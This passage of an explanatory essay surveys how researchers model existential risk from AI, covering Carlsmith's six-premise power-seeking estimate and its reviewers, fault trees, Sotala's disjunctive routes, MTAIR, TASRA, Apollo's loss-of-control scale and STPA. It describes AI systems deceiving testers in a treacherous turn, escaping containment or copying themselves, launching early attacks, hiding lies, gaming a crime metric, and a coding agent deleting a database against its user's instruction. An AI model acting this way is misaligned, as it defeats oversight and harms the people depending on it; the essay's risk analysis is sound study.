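The scenarios in the 2020 survey could also overlap, and at least one respondent was unsure whether to count a nuclear war that a safe AI would have prevented. The published averages are slightly inconsistent. Carlier and his colleagues reported a mean of at least 15% for each of the five named scenarios, which would put war and misuse at 30% or more combined, instead of 26%.

Every answer assumes that a catastrophe has happened, so the shares don't measure how likely one is. Suppose two researchers both give the superintelligence scenario 16%, but one thinks AI has a 1% chance of causing an existential catastrophe and the other thinks 50%. The first then puts the chance of that scenario at 0.16% and the second at 8%.

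## Can the risk be argued from premises instead of a story?

Respondents to the 2020 survey had to assume a catastrophe and say which kind it was. Estimating how likely a catastrophe is means estimating the chance of each thing that must happen before it. The best-known attempt is Carlsmith's *Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?* (2021), a report for Open Philanthropy, the charitable funder where he worked. He wrote an argument with six premises rather than a story about a particular company or machine, then gave each premise a probability and multiplied the probabilities.

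The argument is about AI systems with three properties:

- Advanced capability: they outperform the best humans at some tasks that bring significant power in today's world, such as science, engineering, military or political strategy, hacking and persuasion.
- Agentic planning: they make and carry out plans in pursuit of objectives, using a model of the world.
- Strategic awareness: their model is good enough to show them, with reasonable accuracy, what they could achieve by gaining power over people and the world.

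AlphaGo, the program that beat the world's best Go players, plans its moves, but it has no strategic awareness because it models only the Go board. A chatbot that writes a business plan on request isn't a planner in this sense unless it chooses its output to promote some objective. The three properties don't require superintelligence, and several smaller systems working together can have them. Carlsmith deliberately made these conditions easy to meet, and he admitted that some systems that meet them might not be very threatening, which matters when estimating the later premises.

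### The six premises and their product

Each probability in the table assumes that all the premises above it are true.

| By 2070: | Probability |
|---|---|
| 1. It will be possible and affordable to build systems with the three properties | 65% |
| 2. There will be strong incentives to build them | 80% |
| 3. It will be much harder to build ones that don't seek power in unintended ways than ones that do but still look attractive to deploy | 40% |
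| 4. Some deployed systems will seek power in ways that together cause over $1 trillion of damage | 65% |
| 5. This will grow until it permanently disempowers nearly all of humanity | 40% |
| 6. The disempowerment will be an existential catastrophe | 95% |

Most of the technical argument concerns the third premise. Carlsmith thought it would be very difficult to build a useful system that would never seek power in any possible situation, because present training methods don't let developers choose or inspect a system's objectives directly. But developers only need a system that doesn't seek power in the situations it will actually face, and they can limit its abilities and surroundings as well as trying to shape its goals. For example, a system that would misuse an army is safe in practice if it never has access to one. Carlsmith found it much harder to judge how difficult this more limited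 task would be, so he gave the premise a 40% probability. Cotra's story about Alex, published the following year, describes in detail one way the premise could turn out to be true.

The product is

0.65 × 0.80 × 0.40 × 0.65 × 0.40 × 0.95 ≈ 0.051,

or about 5%. If the third premise has a probability of 80% instead of 40%, the result also doubles, to 10.3%. Raising the sixth premise to certainty would add only about a quarter of a percentage point. A reader who wants to know whether 5% is far too low should therefore look mainly at the third and fifth premises, which have the most room to rise.

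Carlsmith called his figures unstable. Optimistic estimates for the premises gave a risk of about 0.1%, and pessimistic ones gave about 40%. His central estimate moved between 1% and 10% depending on his mood and which considerations he had in mind. He also thought he should add a percentage point or two for power-seeking catastrophes that don't fit all six premises.

In May 2022, Carlsmith added a note that his estimate had risen above 10%, without giving reasons or new figures for the premises. Certainty about the first two premises would have raised the original product only to 9.9%, so growing confidence that such systems are coming probably doesn't explain the whole increase. In a later essay, he observed that people who see a small risk in a likely but uncertain development can sometimes expect to become more worried before they become less worried. On his 2021 figures, learning that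 the first premise was true would raise the total from 5.1% to 7.9%.

### Deployment, warnings and correction

The fourth and fifth premises concern the chances people have to stop the process. Carlsmith began with a reason for optimism. He didn't expect companies to deploy systems that were obviously misaligned and useless, just as people wouldn't fly if engineers couldn't build planes that stayed in the air. A company would struggle to sell cleaning robots that killed its customers' cats. Safety failures can also be very expensive, and Boeing's 737 MAX crashes cost about $20 billion directly.

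He worried about systems that are useful and pass their tests. He asked readers to imagine that scientists breed chimpanzees much cleverer than people. The chimpanzees will design vaccines, cancer treatments and military strategies in return for food and entertainment, but they don't care about helping anyone and would take power if that got them more food. At first the scientists keep them in a laboratory. Then a pandemic starts, and the chimpanzees can design a vaccine quickly. A politician who refuses their advice loses to one who accepts it. Even people who understood the danger would find it hard to keep the chimpanzees locked up.

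In Carlsmith's report, a decision to deploy depends on what the decision-makers believe about the system and on what they stand to gain or lose. Their incentives can be skewed because a company takes the profit while everyone shares the risk. As more companies and governments become able to build such systems, the chance grows that one of them will be careless or overconfident, and the careless ones may move fastest. Decision-makers can also be wrong about the system because it may deceive its testers, as in Bostrom's treacherous turn. Carlsmith didn't consider these arguments conclusive, though. Drug companies also gain a lot from being first, but they haven't abandoned safety, possibly because regulation and legal liability stop them.

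He expected a good number of warning shots but thought they might not be enough, for reasons that also appear in the takeover stories. Penalties can teach a system to hide its lies, more capable systems make fewer visible mistakes, and some developers will continue even when everyone knows about the problem.

In the report, correction means noticing that a system is seeking power and preventing it from succeeding. A laboratory that sees a system trying to open a Bitcoin wallet can easily shut it down. A system that has copied itself onto an unknown number of computers would be far harder to remove. One correction can lead to others, because a frightening incident may bring product recalls, laws and international agreements. Carlsmith pointed out that countries have held back from human cloning, and that nuclear weapons have spread less than he would have predicted in 1950. He also thought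 there was a very big difference between a trillion dollars of damage, roughly the cost of six Hurricane Katrinas, and the loss of all human power. This is why he gave the fifth premise only 40%.

Correction could still fail if capabilities grow too quickly for people to learn from accidents, or if safe systems cost more or perform worse than dangerous ones. In the second case, people who use safe systems to defend themselves would be at a disadvantage.

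### Which scenarios the argument covers

Because the report emphasizes deployment and correction, Martin suggested in a discussion under his and Clarke's comparison of takeover stories that it didn't apply to a sudden takeover by one superintelligence. Carlsmith replied that he meant it to apply to fast and slow takeoff, to one system or many, and to both outer and inner misalignment. The argument requires only that misaligned systems end up seeking power and that this leads to an existential catastrophe. He had discussed warnings and correction at length partly to answer people who think everything will be fine if there is no sudden takeover.

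The reply is mostly convincing. The report covers Bostrom's escaping machine under "unintentional deployment", in which a system breaks out of its training environment. But the argument, and therefore Carlsmith's estimate, leaves out any catastrophe in which AI systems don't seek power. If institutions stop needing people, as in the argument about gradual disempowerment, most people could lose their influence even if the fourth premise is false.

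### Where the reviewers parted

Open Philanthropy asked a range of people to review the report, and twelve of them allowed it to publish their comments. Their overall estimates run from 0.00002% to more than 77%, with a median of just under 3%. The table gives some of their figures, with the six premises identified by number. The last row comes from a separate exercise with professional-standard forecasters.

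| | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Carlsmith (2021) | 65% | 80% | 40% | 65% | 40% | 95% | 5% |
| Daniel Kokotajlo | 77% | 90% | 75% | 90% | 95% | 98% | 65% |
| Eli Lifland | 65% | 90% | 75% | 90% | 80% | 95% | 30% |
| Ben Levinstein | 75% | 65% | 65% | 80% | 50% | 90% | 12% |
| Leopold Aschenbrenner | 25% | 80% | 40% | 65% | 20% | 50% | 0.5% |
| Ben Garfinkel | 30% | 80% | 15% | 50% | 30% | 75% | 0.4% |
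| David Thorstad | 75% | 20% | 0.1% | 30% | 0.5% | 98% | 0.00002% |
| Superforecasters, May 2023 | 80% | 90% | 58% | 25% | 5% | 40% | 1% |

Aschenbrenner agreed exactly with Carlsmith on three premises and disagreed moderately on the other three. Multiplied together, those disagreements make his estimate a tenth of Carlsmith's. He expected the systems to arrive later and thought correction would be fairly easy unless there was an intelligence explosion or long-term deception by many systems at once. He also doubted that a world run by slightly misaligned AI would be a catastrophe, since the AI's values might even be better than human ones.

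Kokotajlo and Thorstad were almost equally confident that the systems will become possible. They disagreed mainly about the third and fifth premises, where Kokotajlo's figures are 750 and 190 times higher than Thorstad's. Kokotajlo thought there were many ways to miss out on suitable warning shots and that society would respond badly to those it got. Thorstad doubted that disempowerment would be permanent and wanted a better argument that AI systems would seek power at all. This is more useful than the range of totals because it shows that arguing about when advanced AI will arrive might not bring the two any closer on the risk.

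One anonymous reviewer thought the report's comparison with climate change was misleading, because far more people can emit carbon than will be able to build such AI systems. Rohin Shah, who writes about AI safety research in the Alignment Newsletter, assigned his own probabilities to the premises before looking at Carlsmith's and got 3% overall, which he later thought should be nearer 4%. Open Philanthropy chose the reviewers, so their median estimate doesn't measure expert opinion in general.

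### The superforecasters' test

Good Judgment, a forecasting company, ran the other exercise with 21 "superforecasters", people with an unusually good record of predicting events. Open Philanthropy paid for it. The forecasters first read the report, wrote reviews and gave their probabilities on their own. Good Judgment then put the questions on a platform where they could challenge one another and revise their answers, and other superforecasters joined in. After a final round in May 2023, Good Judgment took the median of everyone's last forecast.

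The superforecasters were more pessimistic than Carlsmith about the first three premises. Their medians for those multiply to about 42%, twice his 21%. They were far more optimistic about the last three, where the product is 0.5% against his 25%. They thought it more likely than not that safe systems would be much harder to build than unsafe ones, but they expected people to contain the damage.

Carlsmith wrote that the result had made him somewhat more sceptical of his own view, but he didn't move far towards the superforecasters' view. The written reviews had not persuaded him, and superforecasters have less of a record on questions about the distant future. He also thought that the sixth and last premise, which they put at only 40%, is largely a question of ethics. This is a fair reason to set aside their answer to that premise, but the largest gap is on the fifth, which is a forecast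 about events. The best defence of his figure for the fifth is that nobody has a record of predicting conflicts between people and more capable machines.

### Does splitting the argument make the answer too low?

Yudkowsky uses the term "multiple-stage fallacy" for making an outcome look improbable by listing many steps towards it. In 2015, the forecaster Nate Silver listed six stages that Donald Trump would have to survive to win the Republican nomination. Even odds at each stage gave Trump about a 2% chance of the nomination, which he went on to win.

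These calculations can go wrong in three ways, all of which Carlsmith discussed in the report. First, people may judge a later premise without fully imagining that the earlier ones have come true. A world in which careless companies have already let AI cause a trillion dollars of damage is probably bad at correction, so the fifth premise should be more likely there than it seems today. Second, people are reluctant to give very high probabilities. If six premises each deserve 95%, the product is 74%, but a cautious person who writes 80% each time gets 26%. Third, the conclusion can come true by a route that skips one of the premises, which is why Carlsmith described his result as a lower bound. A fault tree handles this last problem better than a chain of premises because it shows several routes to the same failure.

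Soares made the objection in *Comments on Carlsmith's "Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?"*, where he called 5% much too low. He thought survival was the outcome that needed many things to go right. Developers would have to solve a hard technical problem, and he expected society to handle even a fairly easy one incompetently. He also doubted there would be many useful warnings, because he expected few systems to be capable of great damage but still weak enough for people to stop. His own estimate used three premises, at 85%, 95% and 95%, which multiply to about 77%. A reader of *Draft report on existential risk from power-seeking AI*, the post that announced the report, restated the 5% as 95% confidence that no such disaster would happen by 2070, and found that far too confident.

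Carlsmith accepted that these biases are real, but replied that it is easy to overlook how many things have to happen when an argument has few premises. He also tried a version with three premises, at 65%, 35% and 20%, which again gives about 5%. In another version, he estimated how likely people are to avoid each step, and got about a 95% chance of safety. These checks are weak, as he admitted, because he was already used to thinking in terms of the six premises and he adjusted the numbers to agree.

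The other estimates are better evidence, because some people gave an overall figure that wasn't just the product of their estimates for each step. Kokotajlo's six figures multiply to 44%, but his overall estimate was 65%. The superforecasters' medians multiply to 0.2%, but their median overall estimate was 1%. The second comparison is rough, since a product of medians need not match what any single forecaster believes. Still, both gaps are in the direction Yudkowsky and Soares would predict. They suggest that multiplying can lower an estimate, perhaps by a factor of up to five, but not that it explains the difference between 5% and 77%. Soares believed that the individual steps were much more likely.

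### Do the premises have enough support?

Thorstad (2026) challenged the step from having goals to seeking power, arguing in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* that the case for catastrophe needs a strong form of the instrumental convergence thesis and that none of the thesis's leading defences establishes one. A little more power would plausibly help with most goals. An AI that manages a delivery company could use more lorries, for example, but it doesn't follow that the AI would try to take control of the roads, much less the government. In an earlier paper, *What power seeking theorems do not show*, Thorstad took Carlsmith's premises as a leading version of the argument and questioned the mathematical results that others had offered to support it.

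He is right that the strong claim needs evidence of its own. Carlsmith's definition of planning doesn't require the long-term objectives that instrumental convergence depends on. But doubts about the arguments for a premise don't justify a probability as low as Thorstad's 0.1%. That figure needs good evidence that developers will find safe systems nearly as easy to build as dangerous ones. Some reviewers offered reasons to expect this. Garfinkel thought it might be easy in practice to select for systems that don't seek power, and Levinstein noted that humans are intelligent but not especially power-seeking. These seem like good reasons to go below 40%, but not as low as 0.1%.

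In *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case* (2022), Katja Grace questioned a simpler argument: superhuman AI systems will probably have goals, those goals will probably be bad, and the future will therefore probably be bad. She presented her objections as gaps in the case, not as proof that AI is safe.

One gap in the argument is that a system can be useful without having a single goal for the whole world. Economic pressure favours systems that get things done, and a loose collection of habits can be enough for that. The pressure therefore might not produce the kind of agent that would want to take over. Carlsmith gave this possibility some weight. He assigned the second premise 80%, and most of the remaining 20% is for futures in which specialised or non-planning systems do the work.

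Grace also doubted that small errors in an AI system's values must be disastrous. Programs that learn from photographs can produce convincing human faces, although nobody has written down exactly what makes a face look right. Perhaps a system could learn human values about as well. But those programs imitate examples, and the argument for takeover is about systems that search hard for high scores. A program that searches for the image that scores highest on a face detector can produce something no person would call a face.

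She also objects that the same reasoning would wrongly predict that companies disempower humanity. A large company is more capable than any individual, has goals that differ from what people want and gains from having more power, yet this hasn't happened. Carlsmith had already answered part of this objection in his report. Companies consist of people, so human abilities limit them and human values guide them in important ways, while a company made up entirely of AIs would have neither constraint. The comparison still shows that a capable organisation with imperfect goals can operate under laws for a long time, which supports the idea that correction could work.

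### Dung's argument for disempowerment

The philosopher Leonard Dung (2024), in *The argument for near-term human disempowerment through AI*, used five premises to reach a firmer conclusion. They run roughly as follows:

1. By 2100, it will be possible to build AI capable of disempowering humanity.
2. If it is possible, somebody will build it.
3. If people build such AI, some of it will be misaligned.
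4. Misaligned AI of this kind will try to disempower humanity.
5. If AI is capable of disempowering humanity and tries to, it will succeed.

Dung supported the second premise by citing incentives and the difficulty of coordination, the third by citing the technical difficulty of alignment and the number of developers, and the fourth by citing instrumental convergence. The conclusion is that AI will permanently disempower humanity by 2100. Unlike Carlsmith's argument, Dung's doesn't need a premise about whether this would be an existential catastrophe, and it allows thirty more years for the disempowerment to happen.

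The fifth premise looks almost true by definition, but this makes the first much more demanding. Carlsmith only requires systems to be better than the best humans at some important tasks, and asks separately whether they would win. Dung's first premise already requires systems capable of winning against whatever defences people and other AI systems have by then. If "capable" only means that a system could win under favourable conditions, the first premise is easier to accept, but the fifth is no longer obvious.

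Dung also assumes that incentives will overcome caution and that misaligned systems will try to take over. Carlsmith considers strong incentives likely but allows that developers may hold a dangerous system back. He also allows that a system with bad objectives may never meet a situation in which it would seek power, or may try on a small scale and fail. Dung's argument has no separate premise for warning shots or correction, so they affect it only if they make one of its five premises false.

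A reader can find each of Dung's premises likely and still reject the conclusion. If the first four each have an 80% chance of being true, given the ones before, and the fifth is certain, the chance of disempowerment by this route is 41%. To make it more likely than not, the four would need to average about 84%. Thorstad's objection is stronger against Dung than against Carlsmith, because Dung's fourth premise is the explicit claim that misaligned systems will try to take power from everyone, and a weak form of instrumental convergence can't support that.

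## What do fault trees, causal maps and classifications add?

Chains of premises like Carlsmith's and Dung's leave out some routes to disaster. Nuclear engineers use fault trees to show several routes to a reactor failure in a single diagram. A fault tree starts with the outcome to avoid, called the top event, and works backwards to its causes. An AND gate joins causes that must all occur, while an OR gate joins causes when any one of them is enough.

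Take a small invented tree. The top event is a catastrophe caused by an AI system, and it requires the system to get out of its developers' control AND to have harmful goals. The system can get out of control if it escapes (10%) OR if somebody releases it (20%). If these two are independent, the chance that at least one happens is

1 − (0.90 × 0.80) = 0.28.

If the chance of harmful goals is 30%, the top event has a probability of

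0.28 × 0.30 = 0.084,

or 8.4%. A chain that included only the escape would give 3%.

The tree also helps find weak points. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (2026) explains that engineers use fault trees to find "minimal cut sets", the smallest combinations of causes that produce the top event. The invented tree has two: escape with harmful goals and release with harmful goals. A perfect lock would block only the first and leave a risk of 6%, while ensuring that the system has good goals would block both.

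The multiplication assumes that the causes are independent, which is doubtful for AI. A careless company may be more likely both to let a system loose and to give it harmful goals. In the extreme case, where every system that gets loose has harmful goals, the result is 28% instead of 8.4%.

### Barrett and Baum's tree

Barrett and Baum (2016), in *A Model of Pathways to Artificial Superintelligence Catastrophe*, which a journal published in 2017, drew a fault tree for Bostrom's kind of takeover. In their model, a catastrophe requires six conditions, all joined by AND:

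1. It is possible for an AI to become superintelligent by improving itself.
2. Somebody builds a seed AI that can do this.
3. Containment fails, so the AI gains a decisive strategic advantage.
4. People's attempts to give it safe goals fail.
5. It does not make its own goals safe.
6. Nothing deters it from acting on unsafe goals.

Most of the OR gates are lower down. For example, the seed AI could have a new design or be a working copy of a human brain in software. Making the copy takes three steps, joined by an AND gate: scanning a brain, translating the scan into digital form and running the result.

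Some of the gates are labeled "AND/OR?" because Barrett and Baum didn't know which kind was right. One of these joins four types of safety measure that developers might build in before launch: safe goals, stable goals, openness to correction, and anything else. Suppose each has a 50% chance of failing, independently of the others. If one working measure is enough, safety fails only when all four fail, and the probability of that is about 6%. If all four are necessary, the probability of failure is about 94%. Two people could therefore agree on how likely each measure is to fail and still reach opposite conclusions, and it would be hard to see why from a list of premises.

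People who build fault trees can also choose the wrong gate. Barrett and Baum write that containment fails if limits on the takeoff fail *or* if containment of the finished superintelligence fails, but their next sentence describes a case in which both have failed. Only the second version fits their definition of containment, which covers any measure that keeps the AI from gaining a decisive advantage. If the two failures are independent and each has a 50% chance, the probability that containment fails is 75% in the first version and 25% in the second.

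Barrett and Baum assigned no probabilities, because they thought a rigorous estimate would need much more research. They added possible interventions, such as boards that review risky research, and drew arrows from each one to the causes it might affect. A review board might work well on a large project to imitate the brain but badly on an AI that emerged from existing networks. The model therefore shows what someone would need to estimate before choosing between safety measures, but it can't yet rank those measures.

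It also covers only AI that improves itself to superintelligence. Barrett and Baum assumed for the model that losing control to a superintelligence is not a catastrophe in itself, a position they called contestable.

### Sotala's wider set of routes

Kaj Sotala's *Disjunctive Scenarios of Catastrophic AI Risk* (2018) extended the part of this tree that deals with power. "Disjunctive" means joined by OR. Critics often rejected the whole case for AI risk because they rejected one step in the standard story, and Sotala wanted to find out whether the case depended on that step.

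Sotala's main change was to lower the threshold. An AI that destroys humanity and itself has no decisive strategic advantage, since it doesn't end up dominating anything, but the result is still a catastrophe. He therefore defined a major strategic advantage as one "sufficient to pose a catastrophic risk to human society", and counted ten million or more deaths as a catastrophe. A defence could be good enough to prevent world domination but still fail to prevent a catastrophe of this kind.

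With the lower threshold, an AI no longer has to be superintelligent. It might be unremarkable at most things but extremely good at one "crucial capability", such as manipulating people or attacking computer networks. It doesn't have to escape either. Sotala listed five reasons people might release it: profit or competition, crime or terrorism, a belief that it deserves freedom, confidence that it is safe, and desperation. It could also stay officially confined but control a company in practice, because its advice had always been right and no manager wanted to risk their job by ignoring it.

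His summary of the chapter, *Some conceptual highlights from "Disjunctive Scenarios of Catastrophic AI Risk"* (2018), combines these options into example scenarios. In "The wars of the desperate AIs", many groups build misaligned systems that are not yet very capable. Each system expects a stronger rival to appear, so it attacks early despite poor odds of success. People eventually contain the attacks, but only after catastrophic damage.

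A simple model that Sotala took from Shulman explains why a weak system might do this. Let P be the chance that an attack succeeds, and let U be how much the AI values each result. Attacking is rational for it if

P × U(success) + (1 − P) × U(failure) > U(cooperation).

Suppose success is worth 100 to the AI, failure 0 and continued cooperation 40. It attacks only if its chance of success is above 40%. If it expects a rival to take over soon, cooperation may be worth only 5, and it attacks if its chance is above 5%. When several systems compete, a treacherous turn could therefore come early and fail, killing people but giving everyone else a warning.

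Sotala's list is a good answer to the critics he had in mind. But listing routes can bias estimates upward, the reverse of the bias Yudkowsky saw in long chains of premises. Someone who lists ten independent routes and gives each 5%, because a smaller number feels overconfident, gets a total of about 40%. Sotala's routes also share the requirement that the AI's values would lead it to do great harm. He mostly left that question aside and examined how an AI might become able to do such harm. If developers can reliably build systems with good values, most of the extra routes add very little risk.

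### A map of the disagreements

Causes often depend on one another, and a fault tree that multiplies their probabilities as if they were independent can be badly wrong. Suppose there is a 50% chance that AI progress will be fast. If it is fast, there is an 80% chance that people ignore the warnings and a 60% chance that alignment fails. If it is slow, both chances are 20%. The chance of both happening is 48% in the fast case and 4% in the slow one, which averages 26%. Multiplying the overall averages, 50% and 40%, would give 20%.

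*Modeling Transformative AI Risks (MTAIR) Project* (2022) describes an attempt to map such connections across the whole debate. The team started from a 2019 diagram by Ben Cottier and Rohin Shah that showed the main points of disagreement, then reviewed the literature and consulted experts. Their map has sections on:

- analogies and general beliefs about intelligence, such as lessons from human evolution
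- the routes to high-level machine intelligence
- how quickly capabilities would then grow
- whether trained systems would develop goals of their own
- what safety research could change
- how things could end in failure, including takeover and loss of control

Boxes on the map stand for hypotheses, and an arrow from one to another means that learning about the first should change your estimate of the second. For instance, whether advanced AI will behave like an agent affects whether it will try to redesign itself, which affects how likely a very fast takeoff is. The arrows don't have to represent causes. Evidence from evolution, for example, can change an estimate of takeoff speed even though evolution won't cause the takeoff.

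The project got as far as a detailed qualitative map and an initial software version that accepts probabilities. The longer-term plan was to collect estimates from experts, let users replace them with their own, and calculate, for example, the chance of a given catastrophe or the value of a research programme. Collecting the estimates is a lot of work. A hypothesis that depends on five others, each true or false, needs 32 estimates, one for every combination, and few people have considered opinions about all of them.

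Even without numbers, two people can use the map to find where their disagreement begins, though it can't settle which of them is right. Someone who doubts a fast takeover because they think AI won't act like an agent needs a different argument from someone who thinks progress will be slow.

### Sorting risks by who is responsible

*TASRA: a Taxonomy and Analysis of Societal-Scale Risks from AI* (Critch and Russell, 2023) uses a tree to classify harms, without estimating their probability. The tree starts with all cases in which AI harms a whole society. Up to five yes-or-no questions about the people who made the technology then divide these cases into six types.

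| Type | The creators | Example |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Diffusion of responsibility | No single group is mainly accountable | Trading programs from many companies interact and crash the market |
| 2. Bigger than expected | One group, which expects no major effect on society | A popular advice bot persuades whole groups of friends to quit their jobs |
| 3. Worse than expected | Expect a major effect, but no substantial risk | Negotiation software settles small disputes while making governments dependent on it |
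| 4. Wilful indifference | Expect a substantial risk, but don't intend harm | A company keeps a profitable product that harms its users |
| 5. Criminal weaponisation | Intend harm, and are not acting for a state | Terrorists build a harmful system |
| 6. State weaponisation | Intend harm, and are acting for a state | A government uses AI in a civil war |

Critch and Russell say their classification covers every societal harm from AI, because each question has only two possible answers and each answer leads to another question or to a type of harm. They include Type 1 as a precaution, since the other five types assume that the AI's creators form a group with identifiable expectations and intentions. There was no such group behind the "flash crash" of 2010, which briefly wiped more than a trillion dollars off the American stock market.

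Critch and Russell point out, though, that it's easy to make a classification exhaustive. Sorting risks by whether the day of the month is a prime number would cover all of them without teaching you anything. They argue that accountability is a better basis because it suggests where to look for trouble and who could prevent it. For instance, an audit of one company won't find a Type 1 risk. They want institutions that monitor the combined effects of many companies' algorithms and check whether people could still shut those algorithms down.

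The scheme separates takeover cases that are otherwise alike. Critch's Production Web is Type 1. The rerun experiment in Gwern's story is Type 2 if the researcher expected nothing important to come of it. Bostrom's superintelligence is Type 3 if its builders thought it was safe, and Type 4 if they knew about a serious risk and carried on. The machine might behave identically in the last two cases. The difference matters to a court deciding whether the builders were mistaken or reckless, but not to an engineer trying to detect a treacherous turn.

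### Apollo's scale of severity

Governments have started to write loss of control into laws and codes, often with different definitions. In *The Loss of Control Playbook*, Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues (2025) at Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation, tried to make the term more precise for them. They reviewed 130 works by academics, think tanks and government agencies.

A passage counted as a scenario if it described in detail how AI could cause an outcome, either as a story or as an argument. It also had to fit at least one of four official or widely supported definitions of loss of control. Forty scenarios passed. The team could estimate an economic cost for only 12 of them, and plotted those on a chart of severity (how many people the event affects, and how badly) against persistence (how hard the harm is to interrupt). They then proposed three degrees:

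- **Deviation** causes limited harm and is easy to contain. One real example is a coding system that deleted a company's database after its user had told it not to change anything.
- **Bounded loss of control** causes great damage, but people can contain it, perhaps at a very high cost. Eight of the 12 scenarios belong here.
- **Strict loss of control** is as severe as possible and permanent. The other four scenarios belong here, and all of them end in human extinction.

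The boundary between deviation and bounded loss of control is $1.4 billion. In 2011, the American government treated a cyberattack on data as a national-level event if it cost at least $1 billion, and the Apollo team adjusted that figure for inflation. The chart runs from 0, for a cost of $1, to 100, for $550 trillion. It uses a logarithmic scale, so each tenfold increase in cost adds the same number of points, about 6.8. The boundary is at

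100 × log₁₀(1.4 × 10⁹) / log₁₀(5.5 × 10¹⁴) = 100 × 9.146 / 14.740 ≈ 62.

The least costly of the 12 scenarios costs about $30 billion, which is 71 on the scale. An event at 100 costs almost 400,000 times as much as one at 62, though a reader could easily take 62 out of 100 to mean more than halfway to extinction.

The chart's second axis adds no information. Stix and colleagues couldn't find separate figures for persistence, so they used the same cost estimate for both axes, and each scenario has the same score on both. The chart therefore can't distinguish a hugely destructive event that ends in a day from a moderate one that nobody can ever stop. For takeover, this distinction matters most, because permanence makes even a peaceful takeover very serious.

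Stix and colleagues also excluded human disempowerment because they considered it too uncertain for their method. This leaves out much of the literature on quiet takeovers. If AI systems permanently ran the world but kept people alive and rich, the economic cost might be small or even negative, and the method could not sensibly account for the outcome.

The 8 to 4 split describes the scenarios that passed the filters, not how likely each degree is. The cost requirement also favours extinction over vaguer endings because, as the team acknowledged, extinction is unusually easy to price. The more useful finding is that 28 of the 40 scenarios didn't describe their outcome well enough for anyone to estimate its cost, which makes it hard for a government to plan for them.

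For now, the team recommends limiting where companies deploy AI, what tools it has and what it is allowed to do. These limits don't require agreement about which capabilities are dangerous.

### When every part works

*STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control* (Barrett, Bruvere and colleagues, December 2025) borrows another method from safety engineering. It treats safety as a problem of control instead of looking mainly for parts that break. (The lead author is Steve Barrett, not the Anthony Barrett who drew the fault tree with Baum.) STAMP is a general model of how accidents happen, and STPA is the procedure for applying it. Analysts first list the losses they want to prevent and the hazardous states that could lead to them. They then draw the system as a loop in which a controller acts on a process, sensors report back, and the controller uses the reports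 to update its picture of what is happening. Finally, they look for actions that would be unsafe and for ways each part of the loop could contribute to them.

Christiano's city fits this loop well. Officials are the controller, crime is the process, and the count of reported burglaries is the sensor. When the policing system lowers the count by making reporting tedious, the count of reports is still accurate, the officials follow their rules, and the system does what its training rewarded. A search for broken parts would find nothing, but the city has lost control of crime. Barrett and colleagues stress that AI systems can cause hazards while operating exactly as their developers trained them to.

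A fault tree could also include this failure, since its branches can represent any condition, not just a broken part. But someone would have to think of the condition first, and STPA gives analysts a systematic way to look for it. Barrett and colleagues wrote AI-related prompts for each part of the loop and tried them on an imagined intelligence agency that uses AI agents to monitor chats.

So far the work covers only a simple loop with one controller. It doesn't fully address groups of AI agents, self-improving systems or arrangements with no controller, so it doesn't cover Bostrom's takeover scenario or the Production Web. It also sets aside alignment, and Barrett and colleagues leave open whether the method could work for AI whose general abilities match or exceed those of people. For now it is more useful to companies about to deploy an AI system than to people estimating the chance of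 a takeover.

### Losing control to nobody

These analyses mostly assume that readers know what control is. Chin, Chiodo and colleagues (2026), in *Reframing AI Loss of Control*, object that even Apollo's report, which criticizes the lack of a usable definition of loss of control, never defines control. They define it as the ability to set goals that are attainable but not bound to happen anyway, and to achieve them reliably. Having power over things is therefore not enough, since a farmer with a great harvest who can't cook will still go hungry.

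They argue that control in this sense has four requirements. People must be able to set and change goals. They need a working loop of sensing, deciding and acting, and enough capacity to deal with whatever gets in the way. The goals of the different parts of their system must also be compatible enough with one another and with the main goal. Control can fail if any of these requirements isn't met. It also comes in degrees, so a person may lose control of a small matter while keeping control of larger ones.

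So people can lose control without any AI gaining it. Suppose the shops in a region all let AI systems order their food, and the systems react to one another's orders until deliveries break down. People can no longer reliably feed themselves, even though no AI has taken power or had that as a goal. Chin and colleagues conclude that AI far below superintelligence could cause losses like this, and that they have been possible for a long time.

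The definition covers the gradual disempowerment that Apollo excluded. People who can no longer influence their government or economy have lost the ability to achieve many of their goals, whether or not an AI intended it. The definition also allows for the opposite case, in which people don't directly control the AI systems around them but can still get what they care about. When Christiano and Critch argued about the automated companies, they disagreed partly about whether that arrangement could last.

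But the definition is so broad that it covers both a week of failed deliveries and the permanent end of human influence. A government would still need to know how bad a loss was and whether people could recover from it. It would also need to know whether anything had gained the power that people lost, because a system that aims to keep its power might resist repair, unlike a broken ordering system.

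## What changes when a scenario carries dates?

Most of the takeover scenarios described so far could begin next year or in fifty years, so nothing that happens in a particular year counts against them. When a scenario has dates, readers can compare it with events as each date passes. Its author also has to decide how long each step takes, and therefore how long people have to react.

Christiano's stories gave no dates or durations. In *What 2026 looks like*, Kokotajlo (2021) tried to be more specific. He wrote a history of 2022, assumed it had come true, wrote a history of 2023 on that basis, and continued to 2026. He thought most authors choose an ending and then arrange events to reach it. Working forwards makes that harder, though a writer who expects disaster can still choose events that lead to it at every step. Kokotajlo admitted that he had invented a great deal, and that he sometimes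 kept a development he found implausible because he couldn't think of a better one.

### How the 2021 predictions turned out

Kokotajlo published the essay in August 2021, more than a year before OpenAI released ChatGPT. He expected excitement about chatbots to become "insane" in 2023, with enough revenue to recover training costs within about a year. He predicted that by 2025, developers would focus less on making models bigger and more on letting them run longer before answering, and that in 2026, AI assistants would finally do useful work. Collier (2026) went through the essay with him in *Before he wrote AI 2027, he predicted the world in 2026* and called the predictions "frighteningly accurate".

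He also made clear mistakes. He expected the United States to restrict chip exports to China in 2024, but it did so in 2022. An AI system learned to play Diplomacy, a board game about negotiation, three years earlier than he expected. He also expected the chip shortage to ease in 2024, and it didn't. His largest mistake was predicting that AI-driven persuasion and censorship would divide the internet by 2026 into four territories, run by the Western left, the Western right, the Chinese Communist Party and Vladimir Putin. He told Collier that he was probably wrong about this, though he thinks the size of the effect is still uncertain.

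*Evaluating “What 2026 Looks Like” So Far* (2025), a blog post, grades 35 predictions for the first three years. These are its yearly figures, with the totals corrected for a small addition error in the post.

| Year | Right | Partly right or unclear | Wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | 7 | 1 | 1 |
| 2023 | 5 | 4 | 1 |
| 2024 | 7 | 4 | 5 |
| Total | 19 | 9 | 7 |

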